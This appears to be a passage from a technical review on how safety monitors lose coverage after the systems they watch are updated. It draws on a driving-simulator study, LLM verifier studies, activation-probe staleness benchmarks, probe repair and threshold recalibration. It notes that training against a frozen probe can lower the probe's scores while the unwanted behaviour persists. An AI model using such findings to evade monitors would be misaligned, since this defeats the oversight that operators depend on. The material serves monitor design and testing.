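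A monitor takes the place of the second program, except that it checks the work instead of repeating it. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, adapted the model to this arrangement. In the notation used here, with averages taken over all situations the car meets,

$$P(\text{accident}) = E[p]\,(1-E[c]) - \text{Cov}(p,c)$$

The two controllers from the example show the effect of the covariance. Suppose the car meets 1,000 situations in which a queue hazard could arise and 1,000 in which a pedestrian hazard could. The average of $c$ over these situations is 55% for both controllers. Without the covariance term, the formula would give 45 accidents for the old controller and 18 for the new one. The actual numbers are 24 and 25. The old controller had 21 fewer accidents than the formula would give because it failed mostly where the brake worked well, while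 the new one has 7 more because it fails mostly where the brake works badly.

Popov and Strigini warn against an estimate that leaves out the covariance. Testers often divide situations into classes, measure coverage in each, and weight the results by how often each class occurs. Here that estimate would be 55% for both controllers, but the true figures are 76% and 37.5%. Testers should instead weight the results by how often the predictor fails in each class. Nobody knows the sign of the covariance in advance, so the estimate isn't a safe lower or upper bound either.

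Popov and Strigini argue that a checker's coverage is undefined until someone specifies what it is checking. In one of their examples, a program calculates sines and a checker rejects any result above 1 or clearly larger than the angle. If a bug makes the program return 1.2, the checker always catches the error. If the next version instead returns 0.3 where the answer is 0.9, the checker always misses it, so coverage falls from 100% to zero even though the checker hasn't changed.

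They make a similar objection to fault injection, in which engineers plant artificial bugs in a program and count how many the checker catches. The artificial bugs may have little in common with the real ones, so the result may not carry over. It can carry over when engineers know they are reproducing the real mix of faults. For example, a laboratory can test a computer's defences against cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same kind, because the faults become more frequent without changing in character. Engineers can't assume that the character of the faults stays the same after a software update.

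According to Popov and Strigini, engineers can count on a change to a component in advance only if it corrects some failures and introduces none. When a checker reads the predictor's output, even such a change is safe only if the remaining failures still produce the same wrong outputs, because the checker may miss a new wrong output.

Changes in the mix of failures would not affect coverage if the monitor were equally good at stopping all of them, as a perfect monitor would be. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010) considers systems in which one channel is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that engineers can plausibly claim it is perfect. That claim would be hard to support for a learned monitor. It can also fail for a simple one, because even an emergency brake with flawless software can't prevent a collision when the car is already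 too close to an obstacle.

### A simulated car with a better controller

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether this happens with a controller that learns. They had found no earlier study of the question, which affects how self-driving cars can be tested. These cars should crash so rarely that nobody can drive enough test kilometres to measure the crash rate directly. Engineers can estimate it with much less testing by measuring how often the controller creates hazards and multiplying that rate by the share of hazards the monitor misses, which they measure separately. If the monitor's coverage, the share of hazards it stops, didn't depend on the controller, they could keep using the same figure each time they retrained the controller.

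The researchers used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their controller was a single neural network that handled everything from perception to steering. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, and they saved five versions during training, called C1 to C5. The monitor was not trained. It compared two consecutive scans from LiDAR, a laser scanner that the controller didn't have, to estimate how fast the car was approaching objects in front. If an object was within braking distance, the monitor triggered the emergency brake.

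Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed its recorded actions with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Any earlier alert counted as a false alarm and did not slow the car. Otherwise, a false alarm might have delayed the car enough to avoid the hazard, and the monitor would have received credit for preventing a crash it never detected.

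The table compares C2 and C5, the two controllers that were safest without the monitor. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | Coverage with C2 | Coverage with C5 | C2 with monitor | C5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
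| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

At every traffic level, C5 crashed less often than C2 without the monitor but more often with it. The worst case was when the number of vehicles doubled: C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor and 18% more with it. Averaged over the four levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 for C2 to 0.174 for C5. An engineer who reused the coverage measured on C2 would have predicted a rate of 0.107 for C5, which is 39% too low.

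With twice as many vehicles on the road, crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from about 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre as the controller improved, while those it couldn't prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20. Some kind of hazard that the monitor handles badly must have become more frequent, but Terrosi and colleagues don't break the crashes down by kind, so it isn't clear which. The controller may not have become worse in any particular situation. Because each run ended at the first crash, a safer controller got further along its route and could have met situations that earlier versions seldom reached.

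Coverage did not fall steadily as the controller improved, since C3 had lower coverage than C2 at every traffic level even though it crashed more often. Over the whole of training, the crash rate with the monitor in default traffic fell from 0.228 per kilometre with C1 to 0.125 with C5. C2 had the lowest crash rate of the five controllers with the monitor at every traffic level, so it is the least favourable comparison for C5.

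The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the uncertainty can be roughly estimated. A run can contain only one crash, so each controller had at most 600 crashes at each traffic level. Even with 600 crashes each, and treating the runs as independent, the ratio of two accident rates would have a standard error of about 10%. Alone, the 18% rise could be chance, and rounding in the published figures could explain the 4% rise in default traffic. The rise at all four traffic levels is stronger evidence, although the levels share the same routes. The fall in coverage is much clearer, because it was 14 to 19 percentage points and its standard error would be about 3 points if every run ended in a crash.

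An earlier version of the experiment found a smaller effect. In workshop slides also titled *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021) report results from 150 scenarios at four difficulty levels. The monitor's recall, defined the same way as coverage, was 75% for C1, 82% for C2 and 74% for C5. It fell by 8 points between C2 and C5, about half as much as in the later study, and hardly changed between C1 and C5. Precision fell from 63% to 10% over all of training, partly because crashes had become rarer.

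Terrosi and colleagues present the 2022 results as proof that the effect can occur, and make no claim about how common it is. All five controllers came from one training run, and even C5, without the monitor, crashed about once every two to three kilometres. A controller ready for public roads would avoid most of the failures that dominate these figures, and its remaining failures could be easier or harder for a monitor to stop. The researchers also count a slow bump against a fence the same as hitting pedestrians at 50 km/h, so more crashes need not mean more harm. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or a reply since.

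The monitor in this study also could not cause accidents, whereas on a real road hard braking can get a car hit from behind. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a better controller could therefore make the car less safe in another way, by learning bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that set off the emergency brake. They also ask whether using the monitor's alerts to train the controller would make the loss of coverage worse. It plausibly could, because the controller would learn to avoid the hazards that the monitor detects but get no such signal about the others.

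Stale labels can't explain the monitor's loss of coverage, because it wasn't trained and had no labels. It also read none of the controller's internal features and used a different sensor. A learned monitor can lose coverage in the same way, on top of any losses from labels that have become wrong. New labels would help only if the learned monitor's inputs contain enough information to recognise the remaining failures in time.

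### More convincing wrong answers

Evidence from language models covers many more systems, though not successive versions of one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model served both as a generator, which wrote solutions, and as a verifier, which judged whether another model's solution was correct. When the generator was stronger, verifiers rejected a substantially smaller share of its wrong answers but accepted only slightly more of its correct ones.

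A stronger model's remaining errors seem to be harder to catch because its wrong answers are more convincing, not simply because they occur on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found no clear relationship between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that verifiers rejected; difficulty mainly affected whether verifiers recognised correct answers. An effect from more convincing answers would fit Popov and Strigini's model, in which coverage depends on the predictor's outputs as well as its inputs.

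The effect can cancel much of a stronger model's advantage. When GPT-4o checked the answers and discarded those it judged wrong, the gap in accuracy between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%. The larger model stayed ahead, unlike C5, which fell behind with its monitor. The verifiers were general-purpose models following a prompt, so the result may not apply to a monitor trained to find one model's errors.

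Checking an answer more than once doesn't necessarily catch the remaining failures. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses systems that return an answer only if several checks all accept it. Each wrong answer has its own probability $\alpha$ of passing a check, and if the checks are independent for a given answer, it passes all $k$ of them with probability $\alpha^k$. Extra checks quickly remove errors with a low $\alpha$ but remove few of those with an $\alpha$ near 1.

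Suppose an old model makes 80 errors that a verifier passes 10% of the time and 20 that it passes 80% of the time, while a new model makes 10 of the first kind and 30 of the second, the same proportions as in the car example. One check lets through 24 errors from the old model and 25 from the new one. A second check with the same pass rates cuts the old model's total to 13.6, but the new model's only to 19.3. The paper concludes that anyone measuring $\alpha$ has to use the generator's own errors, because a verifier that does very well on random errors may still miss many that its generator tends to make.

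## How an update moves the internal signals a monitor reads

An activation probe reads numbers from inside the model, and their meaning depends on the model's weights. An update can therefore make a probe stale even if its labels are all still correct and the model still fails on the same inputs. The same is true of a failure detector that reads a robot policy's activations. A verifier that reads finished answers, by contrast, still receives ordinary text after an update.

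### A linear probe and a rotation

While a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of activations for every token. The list has 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and 4,096 in the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Write $h(x)$ for the list that prompt $x$ produces at one layer, often at its last token. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant:

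$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

An engineer fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples so that, for instance, harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction a prompt's activations lie.

After an update, the same prompt produces a different list, $h'(x)$, while $w$ and $b$ stay as they were. The score changes by

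$$s'(x) - s(x) = w \cdot (h'(x) - h(x))$$

Moving the internal signals at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the monitor's scores. If the signals for all prompts move equally along $w$, every score shifts by the same amount, which can make the existing threshold unsuitable but leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC can change only if the signals for some prompts move further along $w$ than those for others.

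Suppose a model had only two activations per prompt. Harmful prompts are centred on the point (1.5, 0) and harmless ones on (−1.5, 0), and both groups spread out around their centres with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best linear probe uses only the first activation. An update then rotates both centres about the origin by an angle $\theta$. They are still 3 apart, but the distance between them along the probe's old direction is now $3\cos\theta$. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one follows a normal distribution with that mean and a variance of 2, so

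$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{3\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The recall figures in the table assume that the engineer resets the threshold after the update, so that 1% of harmless prompts set off the alarm.

| Rotation | Distance along the old direction | AUROC of the old probe | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
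| 0° | 3.0 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 30° | 2.6 | 0.967 | 61% |
| 60° | 1.5 | 0.856 | 20% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 | 1% |

A new probe pointing in the rotated direction would have an AUROC of 0.983 in every row, so the update has destroyed no information. The old probe does worse only because it still points in the original direction. Recall falls much faster than AUROC. A 30° rotation lowers AUROC by less than 0.02 but lowers recall by 14 percentage points.

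Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the angle of rotation alone doesn't determine how much performance a probe loses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares base models with successors that developers had distilled, or trained on another model's outputs. The direction that marks unsafe prompts rotated by 30° to 35° in four distilled models, yet the AUROC of the base model's probe changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. In two instruction-tuned models, the direction rotated by 17° and AUROC rose by 0.027 and 0.006. The paper finds no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUROC, and reports that other directions in these models rotate about as much under distillation. An engineer who finds a large rotation therefore still has to test the probe.

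Some updates target the probe's score directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tunes a model to change its probe scores, which rewards moving its activations along $w$ whether or not its behaviour changes. The paper warns that a frozen probe's score can fall during such training while the unwanted behaviour persists. It compares frozen probes with probes trained a little further after each model update and with new probes fitted after each update.

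### Two models, four monitors, twelve updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how much accuracy frozen probes lose after a model update. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and tested the same probes on the same held-out prompts.

One of the four monitors detected harmful prompts, and another detected personal data, such as names or account numbers, in a text. A third separated high-stakes from low-stakes situations, using artificial prompts that Duan built from templates. The fourth, the refusal monitor, separated unsafe requests from safe requests that resemble them. In all four, the label describes the prompt, so it stays correct however the model changes. Any drop in a monitor's performance after an update must therefore come from the activations.

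Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven used fine-tuning with LoRA, a common type of adapter. Duan trained one adapter to follow general instructions, one for safety and one to rewrite text without personal data, and tested each both as an add-on and merged into the model's weights. The seventh was QLoRA, a safety adapter trained on top of a quantized model. None of the twelve is a better successor to the original model, so the benchmark measures how compression and customisation affect a probe and gives only indirect evidence about upgrades.

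Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and random seed counts as one test. With six layers and five seeds, the design had 2,880 tests, but Duan completed 2,520 because three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen. A large drop is a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC. Duan treats a probe as unusable if its AUROC falls below 0.70.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Below 0.70 |
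|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, adjusted to activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Across all three kinds of quantization, 1.9% of tests showed a large drop. Duan attributes this low rate to developers designing quantization to keep a model's outputs the same, which also keeps the activations nearly the same, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. The study doesn't test that explanation directly. It does rule out the way the adapter is attached as the cause of the large drops after fine-tuning, because merged and unmerged adapters gave almost identical results and their large drops were nearly all in the same tests.

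The choice of cut-off does not explain the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning. Duan tried cut-offs for a large drop from 0.03 to 0.07, and throughout that range quantization caused a large drop in fewer than 7% of tests, while every kind of fine-tuning caused one in more than 35%. The exact rates are less certain than the 1,680 fine-tuning tests suggest, because those tests cover only four adapters on each of two models, each tested repeatedly with different layers, monitors and seeds. The published confidence interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, is therefore probably too narrow as a guide to other adapters. When Duan retrained the safety adapter with different random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

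The monitors differed from each other almost as much as the updates did. The medians in this table include the quantized models, which make up a third of the tests.

| Monitor | Original AUROC | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | Large drops | Below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
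| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

The high-stakes monitor lost only 0.014 of AUROC at the median but nearly 12 points of recall, the same pattern as in the two-dimensional example. The recall figures are rough, however, because a 1% false-alarm rate is only one or two of the harmless test prompts. Duan used up to 1,000 prompts per monitor and kept 30% for testing, which leaves about 150 harmless ones.

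Personal-data probes account for 360 of the 768 large drops. Duan suggests two reasons. First, these probes detect a narrow detail of the text, which may occupy a part of the activation space that fine-tuning moves easily. Second, the adapter that removes personal data retrained the model on the same kind of text that the probes monitor. But such retraining doesn't always degrade a probe, since safety training left the refusal probes mostly intact.

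Duan then trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 of the tests, and they regained a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. A linear probe could therefore still read the distinction from the activations, as in the example where the classes rotate but stay separable, though some tests may have been exceptions. Most of the benchmark concerns probes that read the prompt. In a smaller check of 12 tests, probes that read the model's reply lost 0.082 of AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

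### Updates that developers released

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) came closer to a real upgrade by testing a frozen linear probe for harmful prompts on 16 updates between published models. Some updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions, some were single steps in a model's later training, and some replaced one version with the next, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 with v0.2 or Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B.

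The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. In the 18 main tests, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria. However, the old alarm threshold often no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate.

This is hard to reconcile with Duan's harmful-prompt probes, which had large drops in more than a third of tests, especially since a full release usually involves far more training than a small adapter. Shire and Kim chose the best layer for their main tests, but that can't fully explain the difference, because in the first half of their study they also tested every second layer, and only 2 of those 156 tests had a large drop or an AUROC below 0.70. They also fitted each probe to 3,200 prompts, compared with about 600 at most in Duan's study, and averaged the activations over the prompt's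 tokens, whereas Duan's probes read only the last token. A probe that averages over many tokens may depend less on details that fine-tuning changes. Neither study tests this, so it isn't clear how much Duan's rates reflect fine-tuning in general and how much they reflect one way of building a probe.

Shire and Kim's updates are the better guide for someone replacing a model with its next version, and they suggest that the ranking often survives. But their evidence covers only one kind of monitor, and its labels, unlike a failure monitor's, don't depend on the predictor.

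### Ranking probes by risk

A company with many monitors and customised models may not have time to recheck every probe. Duan trained statistical models to estimate how much AUROC each probe would lose, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. The inputs included the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and measures of how the original model's activations separate the two classes.

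Duan compared the method with a lookup table, which predicts that a probe will lose as much as similar probes lost on average. Duan held out one group at a time, fitted both methods to the rest, and measured how well each ranked the held-out probes by loss. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Held out | Best lookup table | Best statistical model |
|---|---|---|
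| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One language model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

Duan had required an improvement of at least 0.05 in at least two of the four comparisons, and three reached it. The fourth tested predictions on an unseen language model, and the study had only one other model to learn from. An engineer faces the same case when a new model arrives. Rechecking the 30% of probes with the highest predicted risk would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than using the alternatives in Duan's comparison.

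Most of the ranking's accuracy comes from simple descriptions of the update, monitor and layer. In ordinary cross-validation, a predictor given only these descriptions reached a rank correlation of 0.669, and adding all the other information raised it to 0.703. If the same pattern holds for other models, an engineer could get much of the ranking's benefit by rechecking personal-data probes first and quantized models last.

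Duan recommends using the ranking to decide what to recheck first, but says it must not replace the measurement. In this benchmark, measuring takes only a few hundred already labelled prompts and one pass through the new model. The ranking would save more effort where the labels depend on what the predictor does, because an engineer would then have to collect new outcomes for every probe.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

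If an update has rotated the activations, an engineer can try to rotate them back. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, which gives two lists of activations for every prompt, and used the pairs to fit a map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones:

$$A\,h'(x) \approx h(x)$$

The old probe then scores $A\,h'(x)$, with its weights unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, the ideal map rotates every point back by $\theta$, and the old probe's AUROC returns to 0.983. Each combination of model, update and layer needs its own map, but all the probes at that layer can share it.

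Duan tried this on 216 cases covering all four monitors. In 105 of them, the probe hadn't degraded enough to need repair. The map repaired the probe in the other 111, so Duan never needed the more demanding remedies, such as recalibrating the scores or retraining the probe with labels.

However, the standard for a repair was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of the AUROC it had lost, or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. The personal-data probes, which made up 51 of the 111 cases, started at about 0.855 and lost 0.13 to 0.15. That left them at 0.705 to 0.725 on average, already above 0.70 before any repair. In the main benchmark, only 231 of the 752 large drops after fine-tuning took a probe below 0.70, so the other 69% would have counted as repaired without any repair. The first condition is also weak. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 and recovered to 0.90 would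 meet it, even though it would still be 0.05 below its original AUROC, which Duan defines as a large drop.

The AUROC figures are better evidence than the count of 111. With the map, the personal-data probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and the harmful-prompt probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. These are the best label-free results for each monitor, but they show almost complete recovery. When Duan replaced the map with a random rotation, or fitted it to mismatched pairs of prompts, the probes did much worse than with no map. The repair therefore came from the match between the old and new activations.

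To fit the map, an engineer needs the old model, or at least its stored activations on a set of prompts. The map needs no labels, but this is less of an advantage when the labels describe prompts, as they do here. An engineer who has kept the labelled training prompts can run them through the new model and fit a new probe without new labels or the old model. The map is more useful to someone who has the probe but not its training data, for example because the data were too sensitive to keep.

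Mapping the updated model's activations back to the old ones also can't correct a probe whose labels have become wrong. A perfect map would give the probe the same activations as before the update, so the probe would raise the same alarms, including those for failures that the update fixed.

Such maps have only partly worked in other tests. Shire and Kim note that Duan doesn't describe how to fit the map, so they tried two standard methods on their own updates. AUROC held up, as it had without a map, but the false-alarm rate at the old threshold often missed its target. They also describe a study that applied frozen probes across the training stages of two other open models. In that study, a label-free map closed much of the gap between the old probe and a newly fitted one, but it sometimes fell short of the new probe or did worse than the old probe without a map.

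### Measuring distances to fixed examples

An alternative is to build the probe on quantities that an update is less likely to change. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by its distances to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. The distance between two lists of activations $u$ and $v$ is the angle between them:

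$$d(u,v) = \arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

Write $g(x)$ for the activations of all the layers joined into one long list, and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ for the anchors. The probe reads

$$R(x) = \big[\,d(g(x), g(a_1)),\ \dots,\ d(g(x), g(a_k))\,\big]$$

In their main tests, $k$ was 300 or 600. The probe's input therefore has the same length for every model, however many layers and activations the model has.

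If an update rotates all the activations together, the angles between them stay the same. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a prompt lies at an angle of 10° and an anchor at 50°. After a 30° rotation they lie at 40° and 80°, still 40° apart. To use the probe on a new model, an engineer only has to run the anchors through that model once, without using labels or fitting a map.

The researchers tested the idea by moving probes between independently trained models, a much bigger change than an update. Ordinary probes fail when moved this way. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and activations, but when Bakker and Louizos used probes from one model to detect unsafe replies in the other, the average AUROC was 49.7%, no better than chance.

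Anchored probes did much better. The last column of the table shows results for probes from another model. The researchers chose the probes that had worked best on the remaining models, without using any labels from the new one.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 96.5% | 94.9% | 86.4% |
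| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 88.6% | 87.5% | 83.6% |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 77.9% | 81.8% | 78.0% |
| Correct answer, general knowledge (MMLU) | 94.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Correct answer, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 89.4% | 89.1% | 73.1% |

The maths task is the closest to failure monitoring. After the model has written 128 tokens of a solution, the probe estimates whether the final answer will be right, and the labels record whether that model succeeded. A probe from another model did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the new model itself. This suggests that the signs of a coming mistake are similar across models, even when the models make different mistakes.

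The clearest failure came on the same task with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model outside the original group. The transferred maths probes had an AUROC of 52% to 53% on this model, while probes trained on its own solutions reached almost 79%. Its activations therefore contained the information, but in a different arrangement from the one the transferred probes had learned. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in the maths test with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Bakker and Louizos suggest this as a possible cause but can't separate it from the model's other differences. Other transferred probes worked well on the same model, reaching 94.4% at identifying correct answers to general-knowledge questions. An engineer without labelled solutions from GPT-OSS-20B would have had no direct way to tell which probe had failed, and the paper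 leaves predicting such failures to future work.

Transferred probes had mixed results detecting unsafe replies from models outside the original group. On Toxic-chat prompts, they reached 87.6% on OLMo-3-7B but 66.9% on GPT-OSS-20B. The BeaverTails figures were lower, down to 57.5%, but the newer models gave so few unsafe replies that the estimates are unreliable. This makes an old monitor harder to test on a safer model. At GPT-OSS-20B's rate of 1.5%, a test set of 200 replies contains about three unsafe ones.

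Moving a probe to a stronger model may be easier than moving it to a weaker one. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model identified correct answers to MMLU questions in a 70-billion-parameter Llama with an AUROC of 94.8%, close to the 96.0% of a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance. The result is encouraging for upgrades, but the correct answer to a question is the same for both models, while the errors a failure monitor has to detect change from one model to the next.

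AUROC can also understate how much a transferred probe loses when it is allowed few false alarms. Bakker and Louizos measured recall at a 10% false-alarm rate, counting correct solutions as the positive cases in the maths task. An anchored probe found 49.1% of them on the model it came from, and a probe from another model found 38.7%. Recall fell by about a fifth, while AUROC fell only from 81.8% to 78.0%. In a variant of the BeaverTails test, the model had to choose between two options, A and B, to say whether its own reply was safe, and the probe predicted which option was right. Transfer lowered AUROC from 94.1% to 84.0% and recall from 82.2% to 60.5%. The positive cases in this test were those where B was right, so recall doesn't measure the share of unsafe replies caught.

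### Anchored probes after fine-tuning

In each of these transfers, the probe moves to a model that someone else trained separately, so none of them follows one predictor through successive improvements. Bakker and Louizos ran another test closer to Duan's. They used the prompts from Duan's refusal monitor and fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 to refuse unsafe requests, with LoRA or QLoRA and only 256 or 512 examples. The table gives the range of average AUROC losses over the four updates to each model, in percentage points.

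| Model | Ordinary probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 3.3 to 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 6.5 to 13.0 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The probe that joined six layers held up best on both models, and its average loss stayed below Duan's limit of 5 points in every case. But this may be because it reads six layers together, not because it uses anchors. The one-layer figures are averages over six separate probes, including any at layers where the signal is fragile, while the joined probe can rely on whichever layers changed least. With only one layer, anchors helped on the smaller model and hurt on the larger one. Separating the two effects would require testing an ordinary probe that reads the same six layers together, which the update test doesn't include.

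The rotation argument doesn't explain the result either. In this test the joined probe did best with the anchors' activations from before the update, which don't rotate along with the new model's activations. When the researchers ran the anchors through the updated model, as the argument implies they should, the joined probe's loss on Qwen2.5-3B after LoRA training with 512 examples grew from 3.6 to 6.5 points. Rerunning the anchors helped the one-layer probes on Qwen2.5-7B, in one case cutting the loss from 13.0 to 6.7 points, so anchors and prompts seem to share some of the movement there. An engineer who uses the old anchor activations has to store a few hundred lists of numbers but doesn't need to keep the old model.

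The ordinary probes in this test also lost far more than Duan's results would suggest. Refusal was the most stable of Duan's four monitors, with a median loss of half a point and large drops in 7.9% of tests. Bakker and Louizos measured average losses of 5 to 8 points on the same prompts and with one of the same models. They used different fine-tuning data and trained the model to give one of a few fixed refusals to every unsafe request. A few hundred training examples of another kind were enough to make the refusal probe stale, so an engineer can't assume from Duan's ranking that such a probe is safe to leave alone.

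## Resetting the alarm threshold after an update

Shire and Kim's frozen probes still ranked failures above harmless cases after an update, but their old thresholds often gave the wrong number of alarms. Recalibration can correct this without retraining the monitor. An engineer runs the current predictor on suitable cases and resets the threshold from the new scores. This is enough if the update has only shifted or stretched the scores, but it can't repair a monitor that no longer ranks failures above harmless cases.

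### Thresholds taken from normal data

Engineers seldom have examples of the unusual inputs an OOD detector will receive, so they must set its threshold using normal data. They score a set of normal cases and pick the value that only a small share of them exceed. For a 5% false-alarm rate, that is the 95th percentile. The scores depend on the predictor's features or confidence, so a different predictor would give the same scenes different scores and a different 95th percentile.

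Suppose scores for normal scenes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for anomalies have mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the predictor fails on every anomaly and on no normal scene. The 95th percentile of scores for normal scenes is 1.645. An update then multiplies every score by 0.7.

| | False-alarm rate | Recall | AUROC |
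|---|---|---|---|
| Old predictor, threshold 1.645 | 5% | 80% | 0.961 |
| New predictor, threshold 1.645 | 0.9% | 56% | 0.961 |
| New predictor, threshold 1.15 | 5% | 80% | 0.961 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.7 × 1.645 = 1.15 restores both rates. AUROC can't reveal the fault, because the ranking hasn't changed.

Keeping the old threshold after an update can look like an improvement. In 10,000 normal scenes and 100 anomalies, the old threshold now gives 94 false alarms instead of 500, but missed anomalies rise from 20 to 44. The operator notices the drop in false alarms but not the extra misses. If the update had multiplied the scores by 1.3 instead, false alarms would have doubled to about 1,000, and someone would probably have complained.

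Real changes in training can compress scores this way. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared image classifiers that share one architecture but were trained with different methods. Some methods, such as blending pairs of training images, narrowed the distribution of each network's highest raw output, which some OOD detectors use as their score. Unlike in the example, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images also overlapped more, so a new threshold alone would not have restored the old performance.

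A threshold can also go out of date because someone else updates the monitor. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that scores text and images from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment and violence. A developer might block anything that scores above 0.8 for violence. OpenAI warns in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so custom policies based on these scores "may need recalibration over time". The published test results can't replace the developer's own check because, according to OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, they date from the release of 26 September 2024 and don't include later datasets or models.

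Updating the developer's own chatbot could also cause more false alarms, even if the moderation model stays the same. OpenAI's guide says a refusal that discusses harmful content may trigger a flag, so a new chatbot that explains its refusals at greater length could be wrongly flagged more often.

### Split conformal calibration

Taking the 95th percentile of a sample gives only roughly the right false-alarm rate. Split conformal prediction adds a small correction that gives a guarantee for any number of calibration cases. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, explain that "split" refers to keeping the calibration data separate from the data used to fit the model. For an alarm threshold with a target false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the procedure is:

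1. Freeze the new predictor and the monitor.
2. Collect $n$ normal cases that neither of them has trained on.
3. Run the new predictor on these cases and record the monitor's scores.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Use the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm for anything above it.

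If the next normal case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, leaving ties aside. It causes a false alarm only if it lands above the $k$-th smallest calibration score, so

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the scores, and it works however poor the predictor or monitor is.

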